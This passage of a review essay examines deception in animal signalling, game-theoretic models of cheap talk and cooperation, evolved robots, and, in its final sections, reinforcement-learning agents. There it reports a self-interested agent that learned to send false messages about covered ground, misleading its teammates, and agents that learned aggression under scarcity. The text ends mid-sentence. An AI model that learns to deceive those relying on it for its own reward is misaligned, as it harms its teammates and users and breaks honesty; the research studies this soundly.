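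### Understanding rivals or learning what pays

There is little reason to ask whether a mantis shrimp intends to deceive, but researchers disagree about apes and crows. Some think that some of these animals represent what a rival has seen or wants, while others think the animals respond to cues and have learned which responses work. Both sides expect much the same behaviour from a well-practised animal, so in the informative experiments researchers put the animal in a new situation and record its first response.

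Bugnyar has run some of the best of these experiments with ravens. A human made two food caches in front of a test bird. One potential competitor saw only the first cache, and another saw only the second. The test bird then got a head start with one of the competitors present. From the first trial, it went first to the cache that competitor had seen and would presumably rob.

Ravens could do that just by remembering which bird was present at which time. To test this, Bugnyar added a curtain in front of the competitors, with a window at the height of their perch. The test bird could see the competitor through the window, but the competitor could not see the caches. If ravens only remember who was present, they should have kept matching caches to competitors. Instead, they stopped and behaved as if neither competitor had seen anything.

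Bugnyar doesn't claim this shows that ravens have a human-like theory of mind, an understanding that others have beliefs and desires. The ravens might instead follow the competitor's line of sight and learn that an unobstructed line predicts theft. Or they might have noticed differences in how competitors held their heads while the human was hiding the food. He thinks this second explanation is unlikely, because the same ravens failed to learn to find food from another's gaze in more than 100 trials.

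Researchers have tested pairs of primates, one dominant and one subordinate, by putting one piece of food in the open and another where only the subordinate can see it. A subordinate that understands what its rival sees should go for the hidden piece, and chimpanzees in the original experiment tended to take it. *Do Tonkean macaques perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?* applied the design to 21 pairs of macaques, because the evidence for monkeys is weaker than for apes. A subordinate may end up with the hidden piece simply because the dominant took the other one, so the direction it first heads, before the dominant is released, is better evidence.

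Those who favour learning as the explanation can point to how slowly primates pick up some of these skills. In a paper on manipulative gaze in chimpanzees, Hall and colleagues note that primates can stop themselves revealing hidden food to a human competitor, but often only after many trials, and that they generally don't cover food that is in plain view. Covering the food should be obvious to an animal that understood what its competitor could see. But a human who takes food is an unusual rival, so these failures may be weak evidence of how chimpanzees treat each other.

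Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, made the argument over scrub-jays more precise by simulating an alternative explanation, in which birds cache more when they are stressed. Sources of stress include a dominant onlooker and failing to find food where the bird remembers putting it. In the model, these failures are more common after caching in company. The simulated birds re-cached much as real birds do, without any intention of protecting the food.

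Bugnyar objects that such models can't explain how a bird distinguishes between onlookers. Van der Vaart and colleagues had already suggested that, for jays, seeing a particular onlooker again might bring back the stress the jay felt when that bird watched it hide food, and so prompt it to move those caches. This is possible, but it adds a rule that the simulated birds did not have.

*Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* tested the stress model's main assumption, that stress makes jays cache more, on live birds. It replicated the finding that jays prefer to move food they hid while being watched. But the jays did not cache more when their caches were stolen, which should have been stressful. This is strong evidence against the stress model, though not against every explanation based on learning.

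The effect of having been a thief still has two possible explanations. Its discoverers suggested that jays project their own experience of stealing onto others. Stealing could also teach a jay to associate caches, a second bird and disappearing food. Comparing birds with and without a history of theft cannot separate these explanations, because stealing gives a jay both the experience to project and the chance to learn the association.

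The most ambitious claims have fared worst in replication. Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017), in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, reported that two species of jay take account of what an onlooker currently wants to eat. A bird that has just eaten its fill of one food is less likely to steal more of it, so other birds can more safely hide that food in front of it. In 2021 Amodio and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, ran five experiments on Eurasian jays, some of which directly repeated earlier work. They found little evidence that the birds responded either to an onlooker's desires or to what it could see, and they questioned how reliable the earlier effects were. The basic habit of hiding and moving food is much better supported than the idea that jays track a rival's appetite.

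Even with these questions unsettled, the caching experiments show that competition matters, because the animals change what they do when an onlooker is added or removed. A comparison of three macaque species suggests that the severity of competition matters too. In the more tolerant species, monkeys mostly took food in front of others. In the more despotic ones, subordinates were more likely to take food when dominants couldn't see it or were busy attacking another monkey, or to conceal what they were doing. Three species is a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but the argument predicts this pattern, since a subordinate that can eat undisturbed beside dominants has little reason to hide what it is doing.

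## Why listeners still respond to unreliable signals

A false alarm or a bluff works only if somebody reacts to it, and whoever reacts usually ends up worse off. Listeners should therefore evolve or learn to ignore liars. Once nobody listens, neither lying nor honest signalling has any benefit. Searcy and Nowicki (2005) wrote *The Evolution of Animal Communication* largely to examine why animals still respond to signals.

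In some cases, listeners do stop responding to unreliable signals. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models a plant that can gain by signalling an attack that never happened, because its competitors then waste resources on defence. But those competitors evolve to ignore the signal, and the dishonest signalling dies out. Dishonest signals can in principle last if they are infrequent enough, and how infrequent they must be depends on what a listener stands to lose.

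### The listener's side of the bargain

Suppose a feeding monkey hears an alarm and can't tell whether it is true. Let p be the chance that it is true, L the loss the monkey avoids by heeding a true alarm, and c the cost of heeding a false one. The monkey should respond when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

or, rearranged, when p > c/(L + c).

If a monkey loses 100 units on average by ignoring a real predator and 1 by running needlessly, it should run whenever p, the probability that the alarm is true, exceeds 1/101. It should therefore respond to every alarm even if about 99% are false. Food calls must be true more often to be worth following. If the monkey gains a net 3 units from following a true call, after accounting for the journey, and loses 1 on a wasted trip, p must exceed 1/4.

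A listener can tolerate up to L/c false signals for each true one, which is 100 false alarms but only three false food calls in this example. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if it leaves receivers better off than ignoring it would. With these numbers, an alarm can be false 98 times in 100 and still be honest on average.

The same ratio also limits how often lying can succeed. While false signals are rarer than this limit, listeners respond to the signal, so lying benefits the signaller and spreads. Above the limit, listeners do better by ignoring the signal, and lying stops being useful. If both sides adjust, the frequency of lies should drift towards the limit, though it could overshoot, or stay well below if lying has other disadvantages.

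Wang and colleagues recorded almost 18 apparently deceptive calls by snub-nosed monkeys for each call prompted by a possible threat. If listeners can't tell the two kinds of call apart, p is about 5%, and heeding the calls breaks even when L is about 18 times c. That condition seems easy to meet if the threats were predators, but the monkeys also give this call when something breaks or falls. If only one in ten of the possible threats was dangerous, L would have to be about 186 times c.

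Hunger probably raises c, because abandoning food does more harm to a hungry animal. If c rises from 1 to 5 and L stays at 100, the listener tolerates up to 20 false alarms for each true one, instead of up to 100. A shortage could therefore make lying more tempting but less likely to work.

Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, found a related limit in a mathematical model of animals that overhear other species' alarms. Heeding alarms usually becomes more worthwhile as predators become more common. But if predators are everywhere, selection can favour ignoring the alarms, because prey can't keep fleeing and still get enough to eat. Unexpectedly, the model also showed that the most useful species to overhear, those that face similar dangers, make more calling errors in total. Most of these errors are of the less harmful kind, which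 for vulnerable prey means false alarms rather than missed predators.

The snub-nosed monkeys responded to a larger share of the suspect calls in winter and in bad weather, the opposite of what we would expect if hunger makes animals harder to fool. But these responses included calling back, which takes a monkey very little effort, and the share of calls that made monkeys flee did not clearly change. Only the time since the previous suspect call clearly predicted flight, with monkeys more likely to flee after a longer gap. Similarly, babblers reacted less when researchers repeated the same recording.

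### Messages that cost nothing to send

So far p has been fixed, but it depends on what the sender wants. Suppose food lies at one of two equally likely places. The finder knows which, a rival must choose where to go, and whatever the rival gets, the finder loses. The finder can name either place without penalty.

The finder can hold the rival to an even chance by always naming the same place, and the rival can guarantee itself that chance by ignoring the message and picking at random. Neither can do better against an opponent that plays well, so the message gives the rival no useful information. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff.

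Systematic lying also fails here, because if the finder usually named the wrong place, the rival could go to the other one. Directly opposed interests should therefore lead to messages that carry no information. The robots' blue lights came close to that, but selection against glowing near food became too weak to remove the information that remained.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the result changes when the sender's interests differ only somewhat from the receiver's. The sender will then in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In an invented example, a finder knows how many pieces of food a patch holds, and every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A companion decides how many animals to bring and wants one per piece, while the finder would prefer ten fewer. Each is worse off the further the number is from its own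 ideal, in either direction.

If the companion believed exact figures, a finder with 50 pieces would report 40. The companion would learn to add ten, the finder would report 30 instead, and exact figures would soon stop being informative. But two vague messages, "under 70" and "over 70", can remain informative. The companion responds with the middle of each range, bringing 35 animals or 85. A finder with 50 pieces wants 40 animals, so it truthfully reports "under 70", because 35 is much closer to 40 than 85 is. The boundary falls at 70 because a finder with exactly 70 pieces wants 60 animals, and both responses miss that by 25.

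If the finder wanted only two animals fewer than the companion did, its message could distinguish as many as five ranges. If it wanted 25 fewer, the message would again carry no information. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that signalling can be more informative when preferences are more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem still holds.

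True alarm calls keep listeners responsive to false ones, which gives a liar an advantage that a bare claim about food does not. A capuchin often gains by warning its group when a cat is nearby, and it may gain by deceiving the same animals when there are bananas. It makes the same call in both situations.

Even rivals can believe each other's signals if a liar loses more by signalling than it gains. *Cooperating to show that you care* calculates how large that loss must be to deter untrustworthy senders. A sender that is indifferent to the receiver weighs the loss only against its own direct gain. A sender that competes with the receiver for resources also benefits when the receiver does worse, so deterring it can take a larger loss. A few seconds spent on alarm calling are unlikely to be enough to deter it.

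People in experiments regularly share more information than cheap-talk theory predicts. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) found that most strategic truth-telling was the best response to what people believed about their opponents, so it didn't have to come from a dislike of lying. In the game described in *Do Liars Believe?*, receivers decided whether to invest based on a sender's message. Most thought that enough senders were honest to make investing worthwhile, and they were generally right, although people who trusted others often lied themselves.

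### One call, several listeners

Crawford and Sobel's model has one sender and one receiver, but an animal's call may reach everyone within earshot. In *Why Animals Lie*, Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006) modelled signals that reach several listeners with different payoffs. Signallers and listeners both changed their behaviour according to what currently benefited them, whether by learning or by evolution. In this model, deception could remain fairly common without listeners ceasing to believe the signals altogether.

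An animal's calls may reach both its mate and its rivals. If it always told the truth, its rivals would trust it, so an occasional lie would send them away from food. If it lied constantly, both its rivals and its mate would stop listening, and it would lose whatever it gained by warning its mate. It may therefore do best by lying some of the time. This example is much simpler than the model of Rowell and colleagues, which they also applied to animals that bluff competitors for mates or territories.

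Differences among listeners can help a liar in a simpler way. Suppose 2% of alarms are true. A listener whose L is 20 times c has a threshold of nearly 5% and should ignore them, but one whose L is 200 times c has a threshold of about 0.5% and should run. A monkey that needs only one place on a feeding platform can therefore benefit from a false alarm that most of the group ignores.

### Capuchins discount alarms at contested food

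Wheeler found that capuchins ignored 70.5% of the hiccup calls given during contests over bananas. The monkeys may have heard that the false alarms sounded different, or taken the situation into account. To find out which, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt played recordings to 24 monkeys that were not competing for food.

The monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and to 10 of 12 alarms prompted by a predator, usually a model. They fled from seven of the false alarms and two of the predator alarms, though that difference could easily be chance. Acoustic analysis also suggested that the calls were hard to tell apart. After the researchers allowed for differences between individual voices, software matched 37% of calls to the correct one of three contexts, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

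Low-ranking monkeys gave 10 of the 12 false alarms in the recordings, so capuchins evidently don't disbelieve low-ranking callers in every situation. They may still disbelieve them at contested food, which the experiment didn't test.

Listeners can do much better by taking account of where a signal is given. Suppose monkeys hear 100 alarms away from contested food, of which 50 are true, and 100 at feeding platforms, of which one is true. If ignoring a true alarm (L) is 50 times as harmful as responding to a false one (c), a monkey should respond when the probability that an alarm is true (p) exceeds about 2%. A monkey that doesn't distinguish between the two settings should respond to all 200 alarms, since about a quarter are true overall. One that does should ignore the 100 at the platforms, since only 1% of those are true.

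But the capuchins may believe alarms at the platforms as much as any others. A monkey with a banana in front of it has more to lose by running, so c is higher even if p hasn't changed. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt call this possibility "counterdistractive" rather than counterdeceptive. They suggest testing it with alarms for birds of prey, which capuchins don't appear to use deceptively. If monkeys at the platforms also ignored those, reluctance to leave the food would be the more likely explanation.

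Capuchins that hear alarm calls at contested food flee less often than they do elsewhere, but look around about as much. Looking around takes little effort, so it can be worthwhile even when the chance that a call is genuine is too low to justify running, and it doesn't give the caller access to the food.

### Siberian jays trust former companions

Other animals judge the caller. Some stop responding to individuals that have proved unreliable, as Cunha and Griesser note, but an animal that learns this from experience has to be fooled first. Siberian jays seem to have a quicker way to judge callers. They live in groups on territories where they store food for the winter, and intruding neighbours sometimes give false hawk warnings to get at food.

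Cunha and Griesser played recorded hawk warnings to breeding jays that were feeding alone in northern Sweden. In one experiment, 12 birds heard warnings from a former group member and a stranger. In the other, 28 heard warnings from a neighbour and a stranger.

| Recorded caller | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average time before returning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Former group member | 0.3 | 437 |
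| Stranger, same experiment | 9.2 | 184 |
| Neighbour | 20.1 | 193 |
| Stranger, same experiment | 15.2 | 132 |
| No recording | 45.1 | 68 |

The jays had lived with their former companions two to five years earlier. They meet their neighbours about once a day but trusted them no more than strangers, so familiarity alone isn't enough to produce trust. The jays also can't have been reacting only to past deception, because the strangers lived at least six kilometres away and had presumably never deceived them.

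Observers saw deceptive calls about every fifth day and perched hawks about once in eight and a half months, or roughly 52 false calls per hawk. Heeding neighbours would therefore benefit a jay only if L were more than about 52 times c. Hawks cause most deaths in this population, but L may still be below that threshold, because a jay that stays can look around for the hawk and L is only the extra protection it gets from leaving at once. The jays didn't ignore neighbours entirely. They left sooner than birds that heard nothing, although Cunha and Griesser recorded that comparison two years later.

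It is less clear how jays recognise a trustworthy caller. Former group members' calls also sounded more alike, so a jay may respond to calls that resemble its own without remembering who gave them. If so, a neighbour that could imitate the group's calls, as drongos imitate their victims' alarms, might deceive the jay.

In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with juveniles all left immediately, even when the caller was a stranger. Cunha and Griesser suggest that they do this because young jays have to learn what the call means. This may be why neighbours still lie, since a false call that fails on a lone breeder can still drive a family from the food. Rowell and colleagues had this sort of difference between listeners in mind.

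### How common each kind of deception can be

When ignoring a true alarm might be fatal, listeners can keep responding even if false alarms far outnumber true ones, but the number of false alarms they tolerate depends on how many true ones they hear. If they tolerate 100 false alarms for each true one and hear one true alarm a month, the whole group can give 100 false alarms a month before listeners stop responding. Twenty liars sharing that limit equally could give five each. A liar therefore has little reason to give fewer false alarms, because the others will use up any credibility it preserves.

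Between rivals, false food calls should be rarer than false alarms. At the earlier values, listeners stop following food calls when there are more than three false ones for each true one, and a liar gives away food each time it makes a true call to stay credible. This fits the remark by Wang and colleagues that alarm calls are the most common form of vocal functional deception. The same calculation applies to threats as to alarms, so bluffs like the mantis shrimp's can also be common where challenging a bluffer is dangerous.

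Misleading movements could also be quite common. In the chimpanzee contest with five cups, following the informed animal beats choosing a cup at random as long as that animal heads for the right cup more than a fifth of the time. Pendesa could therefore have been fooled on most days and still done better by following Chloe than by guessing.

Listeners can limit the gains from false calls by refusing to believe them, but they can't make a finder report what it has found. If it stays silent, they can only search for themselves or watch for cues.

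## How kinship, shared rewards and cooperation change the outcome

An animal that finds food has less reason to stay silent when those that would join it are relatives, or when it shares in what they eat, as Floreano and colleagues found with their robots. But each group consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, so the experiment couldn't show whether honesty increases gradually with kinship.

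Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested five levels of relatedness: unrelated groups, groups of eight clones, and three levels in between. They evolved populations of 800 robots in groups of eight, with room for six at the food, and always chose the 160 robots with the best individual scores as parents. They created the intermediate levels by mixing clones. In a group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third, 14 of the 56 possible pairings of sender and receiver join two clones, so r is 0.25. Six clones and two unrelated robots give 0.54, and seven clones and one unrelated robot give 0.75. They evolved 30 populations at each level for 500 generations.

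The lights became a better guide to the food as relatedness rose. Relatedness and reliability had a correlation of 0.58, so relatedness accounts for about a third of the variation in reliability, measured on almost the same index as in the 2009 experiment. More closely related robots glowed more at the food and less everywhere else. They also foraged better, although scores did not rise detectably between relatedness of 0.75 and 1. When Mitri and colleagues made robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a detectable effect on their scores, so the benefit must have come through the signals.

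All five treatments had eight robots competing for six places and the same method of choosing parents, so competition for food alone is not enough to make robots conceal it. Whether they did depended on how likely a newcomer was to be the signaller's clone, as Hamilton's rule would suggest.

Among unrelated robots, those that could see blue light scored lower than those that could not. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to the sighted robots having evolved to suppress information about the food. Suppression explains why the sighted robots' lights were less reliable, but not why they scored lower, since the blind robots couldn't use the information either. Perhaps some sighted robots responded to the lights in ways that harmed them, as a few did in the earlier experiment.

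The results also show that counting signals is a poor way to measure honesty. Relatedness affected where the robots glowed but had no detectable effect on how much they glowed overall. Among unrelated robots, populations that glowed more tended to score lower, while among clones, those that glowed more scored much higher. In animals too, barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings and ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives, yet biologists take both as signs of more reliable signalling.

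### Cheats that hide their cheating

Cooperation between animals that are not close relatives may instead favour deception. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, consider animals that help only those that help them. These conditional cooperators stop helping a cheat once they detect it. A cheat that can misrepresent its past actions or present intentions keeps receiving help, so it can benefit from deception.

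Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not helping but both do better if both help. Helping gives the partner a benefit b at a cost c to the helper. The population contains three types:

- conditional cooperators, which try to help only other cooperators;
- honest defectors, which never help and do nothing to hide it;
- tactical deceivers, which never help but pay a cost d to hide it.

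Cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a proportion s of their encounters, and fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q. A deceiver therefore receives help in a proportion q + s − qs of encounters, because its concealment worked or because the cooperator made the same mistake it makes with honest defectors.

In a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, a cooperator earns b − c per round and an honest defector earns sb. A rare deceiver spreads if

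b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

which rearranges to

c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s)

The left side is what the deceiver saves by concealing instead of helping, and the right side is the help it loses when a cooperator detects the deception.

McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2. A cooperator then receives 1 and an honest defector only 0.3, so simple cheating fails. A deceiver that escapes recognition 80% of the time receives 1.26 before subtracting the effect of concealment, and it spreads if concealment lowers its payoff by less than 0.26. A deceiver that escapes recognition half the time receives 0.9 and can't spread even if concealment doesn't lower its payoff at all.

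Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, nobody is left to deceive, but deception still lowers each deceiver's payoff by d. Honest defectors avoid this loss, so they replace the deceivers in turn, leaving no cooperation. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) found a similar collapse in a model where individuals help those with good reputations. When the model allowed deceptive strategies, individuals no longer agreed about who was good, and cooperation broke down.

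Deception can last if it gets harder as it gets commoner. McNally and Jackson set q equal to the share of the population that does not deceive, so cooperators almost never detect the first deceiver but almost always detect deceivers once nearly everyone is one. With the values above and d = 0.2, the population settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers. If concealment costs only 0.1, the split is half and half. Below 0.05 there is no stable mixture, and deceivers displace the cooperators and then give way to honest defectors. Deception therefore lasts only if concealment is fairly expensive. (The paper also gives a condition for a rare cooperator to spread among deceivers, but prints the inequality the wrong way round. By the paper's own payoffs, d must be greater than cs.)

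No resource runs short in this model, but a shortage could still affect the outcome by changing what help is worth. Suppose a meal becomes twice as valuable to both giver and receiver, so that b is 3 and c is 1, while the loss from concealment stays the same. A deceiver that escapes recognition 80% of the time can now lose up to 0.52 to concealment and still spread. One that escapes half the time still can't spread. On these numbers, scarcity would help only deceivers that are already good at escaping recognition.

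### Deception and cooperation in 24 primates

If cooperation creates opportunities to deceive, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this in 24 primate species, from prosimians (the group that includes lemurs) to apes. They measured deception by the number of reported cases, mostly from a catalogue that Byrne and Whiten compiled in 1990 by surveying primate researchers. They scored cooperation by giving each species one point for each of three behaviours: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young.

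More cooperative species had more reports of deception. The analysis allowed for the species' evolutionary relationships, relative neocortex size and the number of papers published about each species. Among free-ranging animals, the coefficient for cooperation was 0.96 (standard error 0.34). If the analysis used natural logarithms, each additional cooperative behaviour was associated with about 2.6 times as many reports (strictly, reports plus one), though anything from about 1.3 to 5.3 times would be compatible with the data. Adding captive animals reduced the estimate to about twice as many. Neocortex size, which had predicted deception in earlier work, had no significant effect with or without the captive animals.

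Nearly all the reports were anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson describe the result as initial support rather than an authoritative test. Researchers who watch a species closely enough to notice subtle cooperation may also be more likely to notice deception. Counting the papers on each species corrects for this only roughly, since a hundred papers on diet contain less evidence about deception than ten on social behaviour. The scoring is also crude, because a species that shares food once a year gets the same point as one that shares daily.

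More seriously, the cooperation score partly measures competition. Primates often form coalitions to fight other members of their group, and the search terms for this behaviour included "agonistic support", which means help in a fight. The catalogue also includes deception of every kind. A capuchin that clears a platform with a false alarm could count as a case, although it is not hiding a failure to cooperate. A species with fierce contests over food might therefore score highly on both measures. The analysis didn't measure competition separately, so it can't show whether cooperation or competition explains the deception.

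### Deceivers in a public goods game

Shared rewards kept the unrelated robots honest when their colonies competed as units. Such rewards are much less effective when individuals compete within the group that shares them. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, simulated this with a public goods game, in which players can pay into a common pot that the game multiplies and divides equally among all players. With five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, each player gains a net 2 if all contribute. If one keeps its contribution, it gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4.

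The simulated population had 100 agents, which copied more successful strategies and occasionally tried one at random. Some contributed, some openly defected and some did not take part, receiving a small fixed payoff instead. Others contributed and also gave up some of their payoff to punish defectors. Deceivers contributed nothing but appeared to be contributors, so ordinary punishers did not punish them.

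In the model, deception reduces the deceiver's own payoff. The reduction grows with the number of agents to fool and shrinks with the deceiver's communicative skill and with trust, defined as the share of the population that does not openly defect. With 10 open defectors, 90 other players and a skill of 0.5, deceiving lowers the payoff by about 0.18 per game. With 40 defectors and 60 others, it lowers the payoff by about 0.48, because the drop in trust outweighs the drop in the number of players to fool. Agents called interrogators can also investigate and punish deceivers, and ten of them would lower the payoff by about another 0.16.

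Sarkadi and colleagues compared several kinds of enforcement. Peer punishers give up some of their payoff for each offender they punish, while pool punishers give up a fixed amount in advance. The table shows each group's average share of the population when agents always copied the better strategy. Contributors include the enforcers, and the remaining agents stayed out of the game.

| Enforcement | Contributors | Open defectors | Deceivers |
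|---|---|---|---|
| Peer and pool punishers, deception impossible | over 99% | under 1% | none |
| Peer and pool punishers | 20% | 32% | 29% |
| Pool punishers and separate interrogators | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| Peer punishers and separate interrogators | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Agents that interrogate and pool-punish | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| Agents that interrogate and peer-punish | 77% | 10% | 6% |

Near-universal cooperation ended once agents could deceive, even though the punishers were still available. Separate interrogators reduced the number of deceivers somewhat, but open defectors became more common. Only agents that investigated deceivers and punished defectors case by case restored cooperation, probably because they use fewer resources as offenders disappear, whereas pool punishers keep contributing the fixed amount.

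Even that success depended on imitation. When agents copied better strategies slightly less consistently, only 28% contributed and 20% deceived, even with the same enforcers. This change made almost no difference in the other games. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that rapid imitation lets enforcers form a coalition, but the result looks fragile. At the maximum skill level, deception became the stable strategy with or without these enforcers, because concealment then did not reduce a deceiver's payoff.

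The model may make deception too easy to sustain, because it counts deceivers as trustworthy and so their spread never lowers trust. In McNally and Jackson's model, by contrast, growing suspicion stops deceivers from taking over. Sarkadi and colleagues draw lessons for artificial agents that share knowledge, but the agents in their simulations only choose among a few fixed strategies.

### Separating competition from cooperation

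Competition seems to let the sender gain from a listener's mistake, while cooperation can give the listener a reason to believe the signal. Cloned robots had reliable signals but no reason to exploit them. Unrelated robots had a reason, but as they stopped glowing at the food, their lights became less worth following. Drongos have both reliable signals and a reason to exploit them, because they warn babblers of real predators and also want the babblers' food.

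The honest clones don't contradict McNally and Jackson, whose argument depends on individuals gaining by receiving help without returning it. A clone gains little by cheating its own copies. Both accounts require some conflict of interest, but in McNally and Jackson's it can arise without a scarce resource, and in the competition account it can arise between rivals that never help each other.

McNally and Jackson's account therefore predicts more deception when cooperation increases but competition stays the same, particularly deception that hides a failure to help. The competition account gives no reason to expect this increase. It does predict more deception if food becomes easier to monopolise among animals that never cooperate, whereas McNally and Jackson's account predicts no change.

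*Dominance style predicts differences in food retrieval strategies* compares macaque species and offers some support for the competition account, since subordinates relied more on concealment in the more despotic species. If tolerant macaques cooperate more, a simple version of the cooperation account would have predicted the reverse. But the experiment involved contests over food, which offered little cooperation to exploit. Tolerant macaques might cheat in other situations, for example by accepting grooming and not returning it.

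A simple first step would be to reanalyse the primate reports, separating deception over contested food from deception about helping and adding a measure of how unequally each species divides its food. If the competition account is right, deception over food should be more common in species that divide food less equally. McNally and Jackson's account instead predicts more deception about helping in more cooperative species, even among species with similar inequality. They also predict more deception where helping requires a greater sacrifice, which experimenters could test by varying the size of that sacrifice.

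Robots would allow a cleaner test of whether competition alone is enough to produce deception or whether deceivers also need trust to exploit. An experimenter could evolve unrelated robots in groups of eight, with room at the food for either six or all eight. Half the populations would also have a task that takes two robots, such as pushing a heavy token, and robots would use the same blue light to call a partner to it. If competition is enough, robots should evolve to lure others away from the food whenever there is room for only six, with or without the token. If deception also requires trust, robots should lure others away mainly when the token gives those others a reason to keep following the light. With room for all eight, any misleading signals should concern the token. For example, a robot might call for help but never give any.

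## What artificial agents learn when training rewards beating rivals

Reinforcement learning changes an agent while it is still playing, whereas evolved robots kept the same genes for life. The training algorithm compares each reward with what the agent usually gets in that situation and strengthens actions that bring more than usual. It treats messages like any other action, whether or not they are true.

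Take again the finder that tells a rival which of two places has food. If the rival goes to the right place, they share the food and the finder gets 0.5. If the rival goes to the wrong one, the finder gets 1. Let q be the probability that the finder lies. Under the simplest form of this training, q changes on average in proportion to

q²(1 − q)² × (reward for lying − reward for telling the truth)

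While the rival believes every message, lying earns 0.5 more reward than telling the truth, so it becomes more common. If the rival learns to ignore messages and picks a place at random, true and false messages both earn 0.75 on average, and training no longer favours lying.

The first part of the formula determines how quickly an agent discovers lying. An agent that lies 1% of the time increases its lying about 640 times more slowly than one that lies half the time. A gene for lying spreads in proportion to q(1 − q), without the squares, so at a frequency of 1% it spreads only about 25 times more slowly than at 50%. Practical training methods make agents experiment more than this simple one does, but an agent may still never find a lie that takes several well-timed steps.

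### Shared networks and shared rewards

Designers often have every agent in a group run the same neural network, but this does not guarantee that the agents will signal honestly. Such agents resemble the evolved clones studied by Floreano and colleagues, which signalled honestly even when the researchers chose parents by individual score.

Suppose the sender of a lie gains 0.2 and the listener loses 0.5. Among clones, both robots carry the gene for lying, so its net effect is a loss of 0.3 and selection removes it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action is credited only with the reward of the agent that took it, so training reinforces the sender's lie and discourages the listener from believing the message. A network shared by both agents therefore learns both to lie and to distrust.

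Honesty depends on how much each agent's reward includes the rewards of others. If the sender's reward includes the listener's, multiplied by a weight w, training discourages this lie when 0.5w is greater than 0.2, or w is above 0.4. This condition is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness. A full team reward sets w to 1, which partly resembles selection among whole colonies. But colonies compete with each other to reproduce, while a team can usually earn its reward regardless of how well other teams do.

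### Scarcer apples and more aggression

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) varied the food supply for two agents that learned by reward in a game called Gathering. Each agent moved around a grid and earned a point for every apple it picked, and each apple grew back after a set number of steps. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed a rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no points, so the only benefit was having the apples to oneself.

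After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, an agent gained nothing by removing its rival, and agents did not learn to attack. This fits the turn-taking model of a crowded patch, where scarcity raises the gain for an animal that can send away every rival, since an agent in Gathering had only one rival to remove.

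Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other, and most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. In these, two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones, but either peaceful agent could gain by becoming aggressive.

Agents with larger networks fired more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival, whereas an agent can learn to pick apples while almost ignoring the other player. Misleading a rival also requires responding to what it does, so larger networks might make deception more common too. The Gathering experiments couldn't test this because the agents had no messages to send and the researchers measured only aggression. Researchers still use the game, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a version in which apples always return after 25 steps, so the supply does not vary.

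### False reports about covered ground

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave competing agents a way to communicate. Six agents moved around a grid with obstacles and earned a point for entering any cell that no agent had visited before. Each could see only its surroundings and its own past route. Agents within range of each other exchanged numerical messages and had to learn what the numbers meant.

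The researchers first trained all six agents to maximise the team's total reward. They then replaced one with an agent that received only its own points, and trained that agent while the other five stayed fixed. They repeated this with a self-interested agent that could not send messages. They used the same procedure for two other tasks. In "split coverage", only the right-hand half of the grid counted. In "path planning", 16 agents each had their own goal, earned a point for every step they spent on it, and could not share a cell.

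The table gives the self-interested agent's average points over 100 test episodes.

| Task | Unable to send messages | Sending messages to a fixed team | After the team trained again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from the messages it sent. Cooperative agents' messages were accurate. The self-interested agent's messages, decoded in the same way, gave false information about where it had been or where it was going. This is a sensible test of deception because the listeners had also learned to interpret messages from cooperative agents. The researchers then decoded the listeners' estimates of which cells the group had covered and found that these had become wrong too.

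In split coverage, the false messages only shifted cells from the other five agents to the self-interested one. By the paper's averages, it gained about 63 cells by sending them, and the six agents together covered about 265 whether or not it could send messages. In path planning, the self-interested agent gained about 20 points while the other 15 lost more than 280 between them, presumably because agents with false information about each other's goals blocked one another.

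When the team trained again with the self-interested agent present, that agent lost its advantage. In all three tasks, it then did worse than the one that could not send messages. The team may have learned to ignore its messages, to reach cells before it did, or both. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the training of both sides together for later work, so the table shows only each side's first adaptation to the other, and the process might have continued.

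Their training method also gave the self-interested agent unusual help. It adjusted the agent's messages using

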